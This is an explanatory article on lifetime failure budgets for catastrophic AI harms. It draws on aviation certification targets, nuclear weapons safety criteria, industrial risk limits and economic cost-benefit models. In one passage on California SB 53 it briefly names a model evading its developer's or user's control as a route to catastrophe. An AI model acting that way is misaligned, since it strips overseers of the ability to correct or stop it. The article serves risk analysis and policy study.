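# Lifetime failure budgets for catastrophic AI harms

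## What is a lifetime failure budget?

A lifetime failure budget is the maximum expected number of catastrophic failures that a developer, a regulator or a society will accept from an AI model over its whole deployment. Because the expected number is an average over many imagined deployments, it can be far below one. Dividing the budget by the number of occasions on which the model could fail gives the maximum failure rate allowed on each occasion. Aircraft and nuclear weapons engineers set targets of this kind decades before anyone deployed a language model. The best-known target in aviation is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

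Take a budget of 0.01 catastrophic failures for a model that will answer one trillion (10^12) queries before its developer retires it, a query being a single request to the model. Somebody has to choose the 0.01. That is the budget, written B, and it expresses a judgement about what people should tolerate, which no measurement can supply. The trillion is the exposure, written N, and it is a forecast of use. The failure rate per query, written p, then follows by arithmetic:

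p = B/N = 0.01/10^12 = 10^-14

or one catastrophic failure in a hundred trillion queries. Nobody will ever observe a hundredth of a catastrophe, of course. If a hundred developers each ran such a model for its full trillion queries, the world should expect about one catastrophe among them. For any single deployment the budget comes to roughly a 1% chance.

A request for a soup recipe carries practically no risk, while a question about growing a virus may carry a good deal. So p is an average over the mix of queries people actually send, and a model could meet it even if nearly all the risk came from a small class of queries.

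### What counts as a failure

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. They judge correctness by the system's intended function rather than its written specification, which may itself be wrong, and they concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". They call a failure catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or so much greater that the two can't be compared. For example, a software fault that bankrupts a firm might qualify as catastrophic.

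The budget in the example covers only catastrophic failures, meaning outputs or actions of an AI system that cause, or decisively enable, harm on the scale of mass death or worse. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most advanced models, sets a lower threshold. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The statute lists the possible routes: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. Any of these could also end in mass death, but an incident that killed or seriously injured sixty people would meet the Californian definition without counting against the budget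 of 0.01.

The definition of a failure can change how models compare as well as the total number of failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave several language models 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, a hundred times each, and scaled the results up to 100,000 queries. Counting only harmful answers, one small model, Gemma, would produce 5,361 failures and another, GPT-OSS, 1,262, a ratio of about four. When Broadwater also counted answers to requests that the model should have refused, the figures were 19,504 and 1,715, a ratio of eleven. Counting gibberish too brought the ratio down to two and a half. The prompts were hazardous by design, so these rates can't be used to estimate failures in ordinary traffic, but there is no reason to think that the sensitivity to the definition disappears when failures are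 rarer and worse.

### One in a million of what?

"One in a million" specifies a level of risk only if the unit of exposure is stated, and people often quote it without one. If the model in the example had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on each query, it would cause an expected million catastrophes over its lifetime. Keeping the chance to one in a million over the whole lifetime would require a rate of 10^-18 per query. That rate is lower by a factor of a trillion, which is the number of queries the model handles in its lifetime.

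Safety regulators apply the figure of one in a million to different units. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats a risk as broadly acceptable if a person's chance of being killed by the hazard is below one in a million per year. If 60 million people each faced a risk at that limit, an average of 60 would die each year. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allowed a rocket launch only if the risk from each hazard to any individual member of the public was no more than 0.000001 expected casualties per launch. Someone living near a pad with fifty launches a year could have faced fifty times that risk over the year without any breach of the rule.

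What a risk figure counts matters as much as the period it covers. For an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site, HSE sets the limit of tolerable risk at one in 5,000 a year. That is 200 times the one-in-a-million figure, which is the chance that a particular person dies and marks where a risk becomes negligible. The one-in-5,000 figure is the chance that the accident happens at all and marks where that risk becomes intolerable, so the difference doesn't show that HSE is more relaxed about mass casualties. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives rocket launches and reentries separate risk budgets, both measured in expected casualties. The B of a lifetime failure budget counts events, so a failure that kills ten thousand people counts the same as one that kills a hundred million. A budget of 0.01 could therefore mean a hundred expected deaths or a million.

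The allowed failure rate per occasion also depends on what counts as an occasion. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a program that may fail with a probability of no more than 10^-9 during a ten-hour mission. If the program reads ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 of them during the mission, and its failure rate per input can be no more than 2.78 × 10^-15. If it reads one input a minute, the limit is about 1.7 × 10^-12. At ten inputs a second, the requirement is stricter per input than the 10^-14 in the AI example, even though 10^-9 is a hundred thousand times larger than 10^-14.

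AI agents, which take many separate actions to complete a task, raise the same difficulty. If each query set off a hundred actions, any of which could do the damage, the trillion queries would contain 10^14 occasions for failure and the budget would allow 10^-16 per action. The total risk would be the same, but anyone comparing that figure with a rate per query would be off by a factor of a hundred. A budget set per model also doesn't limit the total risk across models. A hundred successive models that each used their full budget of 0.01 would be expected to cause one catastrophe between them.

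### From one query to a whole deployment

Programs do not wear out, and as Butler and Finelli observe, their faults are there from the start. Whether a program fails is still a matter of probability, because the outside world supplies the inputs and nobody knows when one will trigger a fault. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a dangerous request on one attempt and comply on the next.

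Two quantities describe what a rate p amounts to over N queries. One is the expected number of failures, which is N times p. Broadwater uses this formula to turn a measured failure rate into a forecast of incidents at a given volume of queries. The other is the lifetime failure probability, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure during the whole deployment. To find it, begin with the chance that a single query passes safely, which is 1 − p. If queries fail independently of one another and p stays constant, the chance that all N pass is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. What remains is the chance that at least one fails:

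P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The approximation on the right, where e ≈ 2.718, is extremely close when p is tiny and N is large. It is also convenient because it depends only on the product Np.

| Expected number of failures (Np) | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

At a budget of 0.01, the expected number of failures almost equals the probability of at least one, so "0.01 expected failures" means nearly the same as "a 1% chance of a catastrophe". The difference grows as the expected number rises, because the expected number includes repeat failures. With one expected failure, there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. More than a third of such deployments would see no catastrophe, but the average is still one because others would see several. When the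 expected number is 0.01, a second failure has a probability of about one in 20,000 and hardly affects the average.

Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation and warns that answers from one deployed system may be correlated. A single flaw could produce many failures at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The expected number of failures is still Np, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked, and the probability of at least one failure can never exceed the expected number. If failures always came ten at a time, for example, an expected number of 0.01 would mean a probability of only 0.001 that any occurred. So a deployment that truly stays within a budget of 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, however its failures cluster. But correlation weakens the evidence for p, because tests that share a blind spot are less informative than the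 same number of independent tests.

### Accuracy scores and error budgets

Developers and customers usually compare models by their average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. This average is too coarse to measure catastrophic risk. A benchmark of 10,000 questions can't show a difference smaller than one question in 10,000, so two models with catastrophic failure rates of 10^-8 and 10^-14 per query could get identical scores. Over a trillion queries, the first would be expected to cause 10,000 catastrophes and the second 0.01.

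Averages also give every error the same weight. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) compares a request to rewrite a meeting note with a request to carry out an action on a customer's account. An error in the note means the user has to rewrite a sentence, while an error on the account may mean the model does something that nobody authorised. The paper proposes assigning a penalty to failures that can be traded off and setting a hard limit on the probability of the rest, so that a severe harm becomes "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade". This resembles a lifetime budget, but the limit applies to each request, so doubling the number of requests doubles the expected harm it allows. A lifetime budget fixes the total, so the permitted failure rate has to fall as use grows.

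The same problem is far larger in *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), which proposes a "failure budget" for AI applications that ranges from 1 failure per 1,000 requests, for uses such as credit decisions and medical triage, to 100 per 1,000 for experiments. Failures are weighted by severity, and a critical one counts as three. Over a trillion queries, even the strictest budget would allow more than 300 million critical failures. That may be sensible for a credit department, which can correct a wrong decision on appeal. But the term "failure budget" conveys little unless the harm and the exposure are also specified.

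The term will remind many engineers of the error budgets that web companies use, which work in almost the opposite way. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company keeps its services running, gives the example of a service that should answer 99.999% of its queries successfully each quarter, which leaves an error budget of 0.001%. Monitoring counts failures as they occur, and a fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail uses up a fifth of the budget. Developers may keep releasing new features while some of the budget is left. When it runs out, releases stop and engineers work on reliability until it improves. The budget is meant to be used, and Google does not even want a service to be much more reliable than its target, because the extra reliability costs money and slows down new features.

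This approach depends on failures being frequent, visible and repairable. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99% can return 250 errors daily, so its engineers have a steady supply of evidence about the true rate, and a user whose page fails to load can try again. Some faults at Google are more serious. According to the chapter, if a contacts application began showing one user's private contacts to another, it would be appropriate to take the whole service down. AI failures are also not reliably visible. Of 36 publicly documented incidents that Bajaj examined, 53% were silent, meaning that no alarm went off and people found out only later, for example through an audit or a complaint.

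A budget of 0.01 catastrophes offers no such feedback. The first catastrophe exceeds the budget a hundredfold, and until it happens the record shows none, whether the true rate is 10^-14 or a thousand times higher. At the higher rate, the expected number over the full trillion is ten. Pausing releases after a catastrophe can't undo the deaths, so the developer has to justify the rate before deployment, and ordinary testing falls far short of confirming 10^-14.

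For irreversible harm, it makes sense to set the budget over the whole deployment. A quarterly budget suits a web service because, by the start of each quarter, the old faults have been repaired and users are mostly satisfied. If a regulator allowed 0.01 expected catastrophes every quarter, each quarter would look as safe as the last, but over ten years the expected number would reach 0.4 and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 33%. A lifetime budget prevents this accumulation by capping the total. It also makes the permitted failure rate depend on how much the model is expected to be used. If the model proves popular and answers ten trillion queries with a failure rate of 10^-14 per query, the expected number of catastrophes rises to 0.1, ten times the budget of 0.01, even though the model is no less reliable. The developer would then have to withdraw it after the first trillion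 queries or show that its failure rate was ten times lower than originally required.

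## How did aviation and nuclear weapons engineers set their budgets?

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from a rough estimate that British regulators made when certifying Concorde, and it is still the standard. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance on airliner systems, gives the steps of the estimate in an appendix. JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, an older text from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, gives the same steps. The people responsible for American nuclear weapons also began with a total risk that they thought the country could bear, but they based it on floods and earthquakes. For more than a decade, different agencies used numbers that measured different things.

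### From the accident record to 10^-9

In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe airliner accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that 10% of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, such as hydraulics or electrical power. That made one systems accident per ten million hours, or 10^-7 per hour, and they judged that a new design should not exceed that rate.

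The total was hard to apply. Nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until someone had analysed every system on board and added up the results. So the regulators shared it out in advance. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 catastrophic "failure conditions", a failure condition being a dangerous state, such as the loss of all flight controls, that one or more faults can bring about. An equal share for each gave the familiar figure:

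10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The figure of a hundred conditions was a guess, and JAA says the regulators chose it "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, all at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident every million hours, the same as the earlier rate from all causes combined.

Accounts differ on how demanding the target was. According to the American and European guidance, it would keep systems accidents at their existing rate. The International Federation of Airworthiness puts the earlier rate at four systems accidents per ten million hours. If that is right, the target would have cut them by three quarters. The first account fits the FAA's reason for adopting numerical limits in 1982, which was to keep the accident rate from rising as aircraft gained more systems whose failure could bring them down.

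The limit is stated per hour, but it amounts to a lifetime budget. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the predicted number of times a failure condition will occur over the operating life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. This is B/N, with flight hours in place of queries. The verbal standard, that a catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", covers the same period. It means that nobody expects the condition to happen to any aeroplane of the type while the type is in service.

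Whether a rate of 10^-9 per hour matches the words "not expected" depends on how many hours the aircraft type flies in total. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 100,000 hours over 30 years, or roughly nine hours a day, flies 100 million hours. The expected number of failures is then 0.1, which gives about a 90% chance that the failure never occurs. "Not expected" is a fair description of those odds.

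That holds for one failure condition. If all hundred were exactly at the limit, as the original division permits, the same fleet would be expected to have ten catastrophic systems failures in its lifetime, a thousand times the AI example's budget of 0.01. Most conditions on a real aircraft should be well below the limit, and the FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals. The harms also differ in size. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

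### What the aviation number does not cover

An aircraft can meet the 10^-9 limit in calculations and still fail certification. Under the American rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, with narrow exceptions. The FAA also won't accept a calculated 10^-9 if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

One of FAA's worked examples shows how the two kinds of requirement interact. A component has a 5 × 10^-5 chance of failing during a flight of two and a half hours. A second component, whose failure would go unnoticed, has a 10^-5 chance of already being broken. If the two fail independently, the chance of both failures together is 5 × 10^-10 per flight, well within the limit. FAA still rejects the design because, once the hidden fault is present, safety depends on the first component alone. That component fails twice in 100,000 hours,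 and FAA allows no more than about one failure in that time.

The example also shows how engineers can reach such tiny numbers without waiting a billion hours. They multiply failure rates that are large enough to measure, and they look hard for anything that could make both parts fail together. This method requires measured failure rates for each part, and it does not work for software. JAA excludes software from the calculation because it is not feasible to assess the number and kind of errors that remain after testing. For complex systems, FAA relies on "development assurance", a disciplined process of specifying, building and checking that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm grows. So the best-known failure budget in engineering does not require manufacturers to measure a rate of 10^-9 for their software.

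Two further omissions matter for any comparison with AI. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by flight crews and maintenance workers, so analysts instead check that the crew would notice a problem and have a reasonable chance of dealing with it. The analysis also covers external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage or other deliberate acts.

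### Bombs and natural disasters

In June 1955 an office of the US Army completed a study of how often the country could tolerate an accidental explosion of one of its own nuclear weapons. No copy appears to be available, and researchers know about it mainly from *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), in which the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project reviewed the Army's figures to set requirements for future weapons. "Premature" was the military's word for a detonation before the intended time.

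The Army's analysts assigned each major American disaster of the previous fifty years an equivalent nuclear yield, based on its deaths and property damage. They then plotted how often disasters of each size occurred. They reasoned that the nation had survived these disasters, so it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. The table gives their peacetime limits and the ten-year probability each implies.

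| Yield of weapon | Accidental detonations accepted per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) | 0.01% |
| 1–10 megatons | 0.00005 | 0.05% |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 0.3% |
| 10–100 kilotons | 0.002 | 2% |
| 1–10 kilotons | 0.008 (1 in 125) | 8% |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 0.05 | 39% |

Each limit covers every American weapon in its size class. Together the limits allow 0.06 detonations a year, or about one every 17 years, and the smallest weapons account for more than four fifths of that. The 1957 reviewers found the ten-year figure for the smallest weapons too high and recommended a stricter limit.

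The reviewers also doubted the comparison. They wrote that people tend to see a flood as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would probably blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists for a nuclear accident, and the political reaction could cripple weapons programmes. An accidental explosion might also look like an attack and provoke retaliation. A count of deaths and damaged buildings leaves out both effects. The reviewers called the Army's figures debatable but used them because they had found no other study that might offer a logical basis for a limit.

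In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman tried to work out how the Army had set its limits. He noticed that the limit rises by a factor of roughly five with each tenfold drop in yield. The radius of destruction grows as the cube root of the yield, so the area destroyed grows as the two-thirds power, and a weapon with a tenth of the yield should kill about 4.6 times fewer people. If the Army aimed to keep expected deaths constant, the permitted frequency should rise by the same factor. At the bottom of the table, however, the Army's limit is more than twice what this rule predicts.

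Hellman then tried to work out how many deaths the Army had been willing to accept. Natural disasters kill about 500 Americans in an average year. An explosion with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year would have to kill 50 million people to cause 500 expected deaths a year. That was about a third of the US population at the time, and Hellman called the figure "ridiculously high" for a single bomb. He wondered whether the analysts had assumed a worst case or been sloppy.

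The 1957 report offers another possible explanation. It states that the Army's wartime limits correspond to the actual rate of natural disasters, and that the peacetime limits are about ten times lower. On that reading, the accepted toll is 50 expected deaths a year, and the implied number killed by the largest bomb falls to five million, a far more plausible figure for a hydrogen bomb exploding near a large city. This reading would also mean that the Army demanded a tenfold margin in peacetime instead of treating nuclear accidents as equivalent to natural disasters.

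Hellman also objected that the 1957 report calculates the assurance of having no accident over only ten years, which he thought far too short. Ten years was the report's assumed average life of a weapon. This objection is harder to answer, because the military replaces old weapons with new ones and the risk to the country continues. If the chance of a detonation is 1 in 125 a year, the chance of at least one is 8% over ten years and 33% over fifty.

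The budget also covered only accidents. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman applied the same criterion to a full-scale nuclear war and got a limit of about 1 in 200,000 a year. His preliminary estimate of the actual risk was 100 to 1,000 times higher. Engineers can meet a strict limit on accidental detonation even when nobody has set a limit for the larger danger from the same weapons.

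### One weapon or all of them?

Weapon designers needed a limit for each weapon, so the 1957 authors divided the total. They multiplied the accepted number of accidents per year by the life of a weapon in years, then divided by the number of weapons of that yield in the stockpile. The real numbers were secret, but the method is easy to follow with an invented stockpile of 1,000 of the largest bombs:

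(0.00001 accidents a year × 10 years) ÷ 1,000 weapons = 10^-7 per weapon lifetime

The report's general design goal was also 10^-7, or 1 in 10 million per weapon, and it covered every cause, including faulty components, human error, handling accidents and sabotage. The report allowed components only a tenth of this total, based on a guess that human error was about ten times as likely as component failure to set off a weapon. If the goal would make a weapon militarily unusable, designers could accept 1 in 50,000 for a large weapon ready for use, such as one loaded on an aircraft, and 1 in 10,000 for a small one. These exceptions raised the permitted risk by factors of 200 and 1,000.

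The 1957 report surveyed safety requirements proposed or approved over the previous fifteen months and found figures that varied without explanation and definitions that did not match. One draft set a limit of 1 in 200,000 for storage, transport and handling without stating a period. The inconsistency persisted into the late 1960s, when some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation assuming an accident had already happened and others included the chance of the accident, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident* by the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, and to a year or a lifetime.

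For 30,000 weapons that each last 30 years, a limit of one in a million per weapon per year permits 0.9 expected detonations. If the one-in-a-million limit instead applies to the whole stockpile over its whole life, it permits 0.000001, so two officials quoting the same number could mean limits that differ by a factor of 900,000.

Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that passed military requirements to the Atomic Energy Commission, settled the matter in a letter of 14 March 1968. A bomber carrying four nuclear weapons had crashed near Thule in Greenland less than two months earlier. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces Walske's wording. Before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

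- "1 in 10^9 per bomb (warhead) lifetime" in normal storage and operation;
- "1 in 10^6 per warhead exposure or accident" in abnormal environments.

Walske classed an environment as normal if the weapon should still work reliably after exposure to it, and as abnormal if it need not, as in a fire or a crash. In later versions of the criteria, an explosion counts if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. According to Weaver, essentially the same standards apply today.

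The first criterion is a lifetime limit for a single weapon. For an assumed stockpile of 30,000, the total comes to:

30,000 × 10^-9 = 3 × 10^-5

or about 1 in 33,000 that any weapon in the stockpile detonates by accident under normal conditions during its life. Spread over 30 years, this is one in a million a year, ten times lower than the Army had accepted in 1955 for the largest weapons alone. Part of the difference is a matter of scope. Walske's limits cover only malfunctioning components, in the absence of any input except specified signals, so they leave out much of the human error and all of the sabotage that the authors of 1957 had tried to count. On component failure in storage the two standards are a factor of ten apart, 1 in 100 million per weapon lifetime against 1 in a billion.

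The second criterion has no lifetime total, because it doesn't limit the number of accidents. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents. If each had involved four weapons that just met the criterion, the combined allowance would have been 128 in a million, about four times the allowance for the entire stockpile under normal conditions. Ending the airborne alert, under which American bombers carried nuclear weapons around the clock, did more to limit the number of exposures than anything in Walske's letter. The United States ended it the day after the crash at Thule.

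Even with clear units, engineers could not prove that the limits were met. According to Weaver, Sandia's safety engineers soon concluded that too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistical estimate, and they turned from probabilities to design principles.

### Limits per year in other industries

Nuclear power station operators face limits that fall between these two cases. In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Like the Army in 1955, the Commission set its limit relative to existing risks to the public. It also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once per million years of reactor operation. At that rate, a hundred reactors running for forty years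 would produce an expected 0.004 large releases, the same order of magnitude as the 0.01 in the AI example.

A yearly limit can look stricter than it is because risk accumulates over years and across sites. HSE's limit for an accident that kills fifty people at one industrial site is one in 5,000 a year, or 0.8% over forty years. Ten sites at that limit would be expected to have 0.08 such accidents between them over the same period.

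### What AI developers can borrow

In aviation and in nuclear weapons, someone first judged what total risk was tolerable and then divided it among the things that could fail. AI developers can do the same arithmetic, but they have much less evidence to base it on. British regulators based their starting figure on millions of flight hours, and once airlines were flying the new designs, regulators could use the accident record to check whether the target was working. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde values because safety in service has remained acceptable. No comparable record exists of mass deaths caused by AI. The Army had no record of accidental nuclear explosions either, so it used the record of natural disasters instead. Its reviewers' doubts would apply equally to an AI budget based on pandemics or earthquakes.

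The divisor is also less certain for AI models. An aircraft manufacturer knows how many aeroplanes it has sold and can forecast their flying hours fairly well, and the military knows how many warheads it has. An AI developer can count the queries that pass through its own servers. But once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy and nobody counts the queries, so N is a guess.

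Aviation's limit and Walske's also exclude deliberate acts, which is defensible when guards and locked doors protect the machine from saboteurs. An AI model, however, takes requests from the public, and some users want to cause harm. California's law includes expert help with a biological weapon among its routes to catastrophe, and that help begins with a person asking for it. A failure budget for AI has to count these harmful requests. Their number depends on what people decide to attempt, and there is no measured rate for that as there is for component failures.

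## How many catastrophic AI failures would be tolerable, and who decides?

No major AI law sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, and the 0.01 in the running example is only an illustration. There are four main ways to choose an actual value for B: match the limits in other industries, cap the expected number of deaths, weigh the risk against the benefits, or count only the risk that a model adds to what already exists. These methods give values that differ by many orders of magnitude.

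### Matching other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed industries from aviation to shipping and found that most regulators have copied their limits from other regulators. There is a good case for copying, since people already live with the resulting risks, and a developer who faces the same limit as a chemical plant can't easily complain of unfair treatment. Some regulators have also looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, or at the risks of a competing technology. For example, American nuclear regulators compared reactors with coal-fired power stations.

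Many regulators have settled on one in a million per year as the acceptable risk to any one person. Because they copied each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable risk of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. A model in service for two years would get a budget of 2 × 10^-6 under the British limit and 2 × 10^-11 under the Swiss one. The 0.01 in the running example is 5,000 times the British budget. A regulator who wants to copy an existing limit must first decide which industry AI resembles, although no accident in any of these industries could kill everyone.

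In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, takes one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and argues that the figure for human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He gave a similar answer on 2 December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that humanity would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", which he compared with the background risk from asteroids.

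Russell concludes that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The article also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, puts it at 10%. Neither estimate has a stated time period. Spread over ten years, the risk would be between 1% and 3% a year, at least a million times Russell's looser limit. But these estimates are personal guesses, and Russell testified that he could not say where such estimates come from.

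Writers on AI risk often cite an older figure, three in a million, which they attribute to the physicist Arthur Compton. The evidence for this story is too weak for it to serve as a precedent. Early in the Manhattan Project, calculations suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* recounts that Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, who had hired him. Compton supposedly decided that the project should stop if the chance exceeded three in a million. That number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton and was paraphrasing him. Compton's memoir, published three years earlier, describes the scare without giving a figure. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later insisted that the reaction was impossible, not merely improbable.

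### Capping expected deaths

A regulator could start from a tolerable number of expected deaths, D, and divide it by the number of people an average catastrophic failure would kill:

B = D ÷ (deaths per failure)

If society accepted 100 expected deaths over a model's deployment and a failure would kill ten million people, B would be 10^-5. This method weights every life equally and makes very different dangers comparable. The table applies it to the limits above and to the Dutch limit for nuclear accidents.

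| Limit | Deaths in the event | Accepted probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 | 10^-6 per year | 0.001 per year |
| Netherlands, nuclear accidents | 1,000 | 10^-9 per year | 0.000001 per year |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 | 10^-11 per year | 0.00000001 per year |
| Russell, extinction | about 8 billion | 10^-8 per year | about 80 per year |
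| Compton, as reported by Buck | about 2.3 billion | 3 × 10^-6, once | about 7,000 |

Russell's limit, which he means to be strict, allows 80,000 times as many expected deaths as the British one. To match the British figure, the chance of extinction would have to be about one in eight trillion per year.

The Dutch regulator gives deaths in large accidents more than equal weight. It accepts a frequency of 10^-5/N² per year for an accident that kills 10 × N people, so when the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold. For an event with ten million deaths, which is far beyond the formula's intended use, the limit would be 10^-17 per year. Holding expected deaths constant from the same starting point would give 10^-11. One reason to be this averse to large disasters is that ten million deaths at once could destroy the hospitals, governments and supply chains that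 survivors depend on, while the same number spread over decades would not.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how many people an AI catastrophe would kill. "Mass death or worse" covers everything from a hundred thousand deaths to eight billion, and the worst cases dominate the average. If one catastrophe in a thousand ended in extinction, the average toll would be at least eight million, however few people the other 999 killed.

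### Weighing risk against benefit

Neither of these methods accounts for what society gets in return for the risk. Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators have estimated that benefit systematically. Shipping regulators are the notable exception. They used company revenues to estimate how much benefit aviation produces for each death it causes, then applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it.

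The economist Charles Jones has worked through the trade-off for AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he imagines a technology that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year of use. People should keep using it as long as

g > δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. In the United States v is about six, so the growth is worth the risk at first (10% against 6%). As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to further consumption, and they should stop when v reaches ten.

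How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should continue for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, at a rate economists also consider realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. This assumption about tastes changes the acceptable risk more than sevenfold, and even the lower figure is about four times the 1% in the running example.

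Jones also estimates how much reducing the risk is worth. American regulators value a statistical life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified even if future generations are given no weight.

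If a catastrophe would kill ten million people, the budget of 0.01 allows 100,000 expected deaths, or $1 trillion at the same price per death. Spread over a trillion queries, that is a dollar per query. Many queries are surely worth less than that to the people who send them.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to this kind of decision, because the uncertainty is so large and many of the harms are hard to quantify. Cost-benefit analysis also adds up gains and losses without regard to who benefits and who is harmed. A profitable model could pass even if its owners and users got most of the benefit and everyone else shared the risk.

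### Counting only what a model adds

Without AI, people can already break into computer networks, and some could make a biological weapon. It seems unfair to blame a developer for a disaster that would have happened anyway, so many companies count only marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk without it. Koessler and colleagues favour this approach for existing dangers, provided the increase is stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. For a new danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

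It is hard to choose a baseline for measuring the risk a model adds. Ziosi and colleagues show that developers have compared their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models. If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each model adds no risk compared with its rival, even though the two together created all of the risk.

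The same thing can happen over time. Suppose each new model adds 0.002 expected catastrophes to the risk from the one before. Every model would pass a marginal limit of 0.01, but the tenth would carry a risk of 0.02. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI uses one for its threshold on biological and chemical weapons, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. But as time passes, it becomes harder to judge what someone could have done with only those tools.

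### Turning a budget into decisions

A developer can measure a model's benchmark score directly, but not its risk. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a way to connect the two. They treat the tolerated risk as a budget that a developer can divide among different capabilities. A company that wants a better coding model might allocate more of the budget to AI-assisted cyberattacks, leaving less for other risks.

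The developer then translates each allocation into measures of how capable the model is in the dangerous area and how well the safeguards work. For a given tolerance, a higher capability score requires stronger safeguards. In the paper's invented example, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking tasks needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't provide the required safeguards, it has to pause development.

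Unlike B, this budget is renewed every year. One sample tolerance is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, that would allow a 65% chance of at least one such attack.

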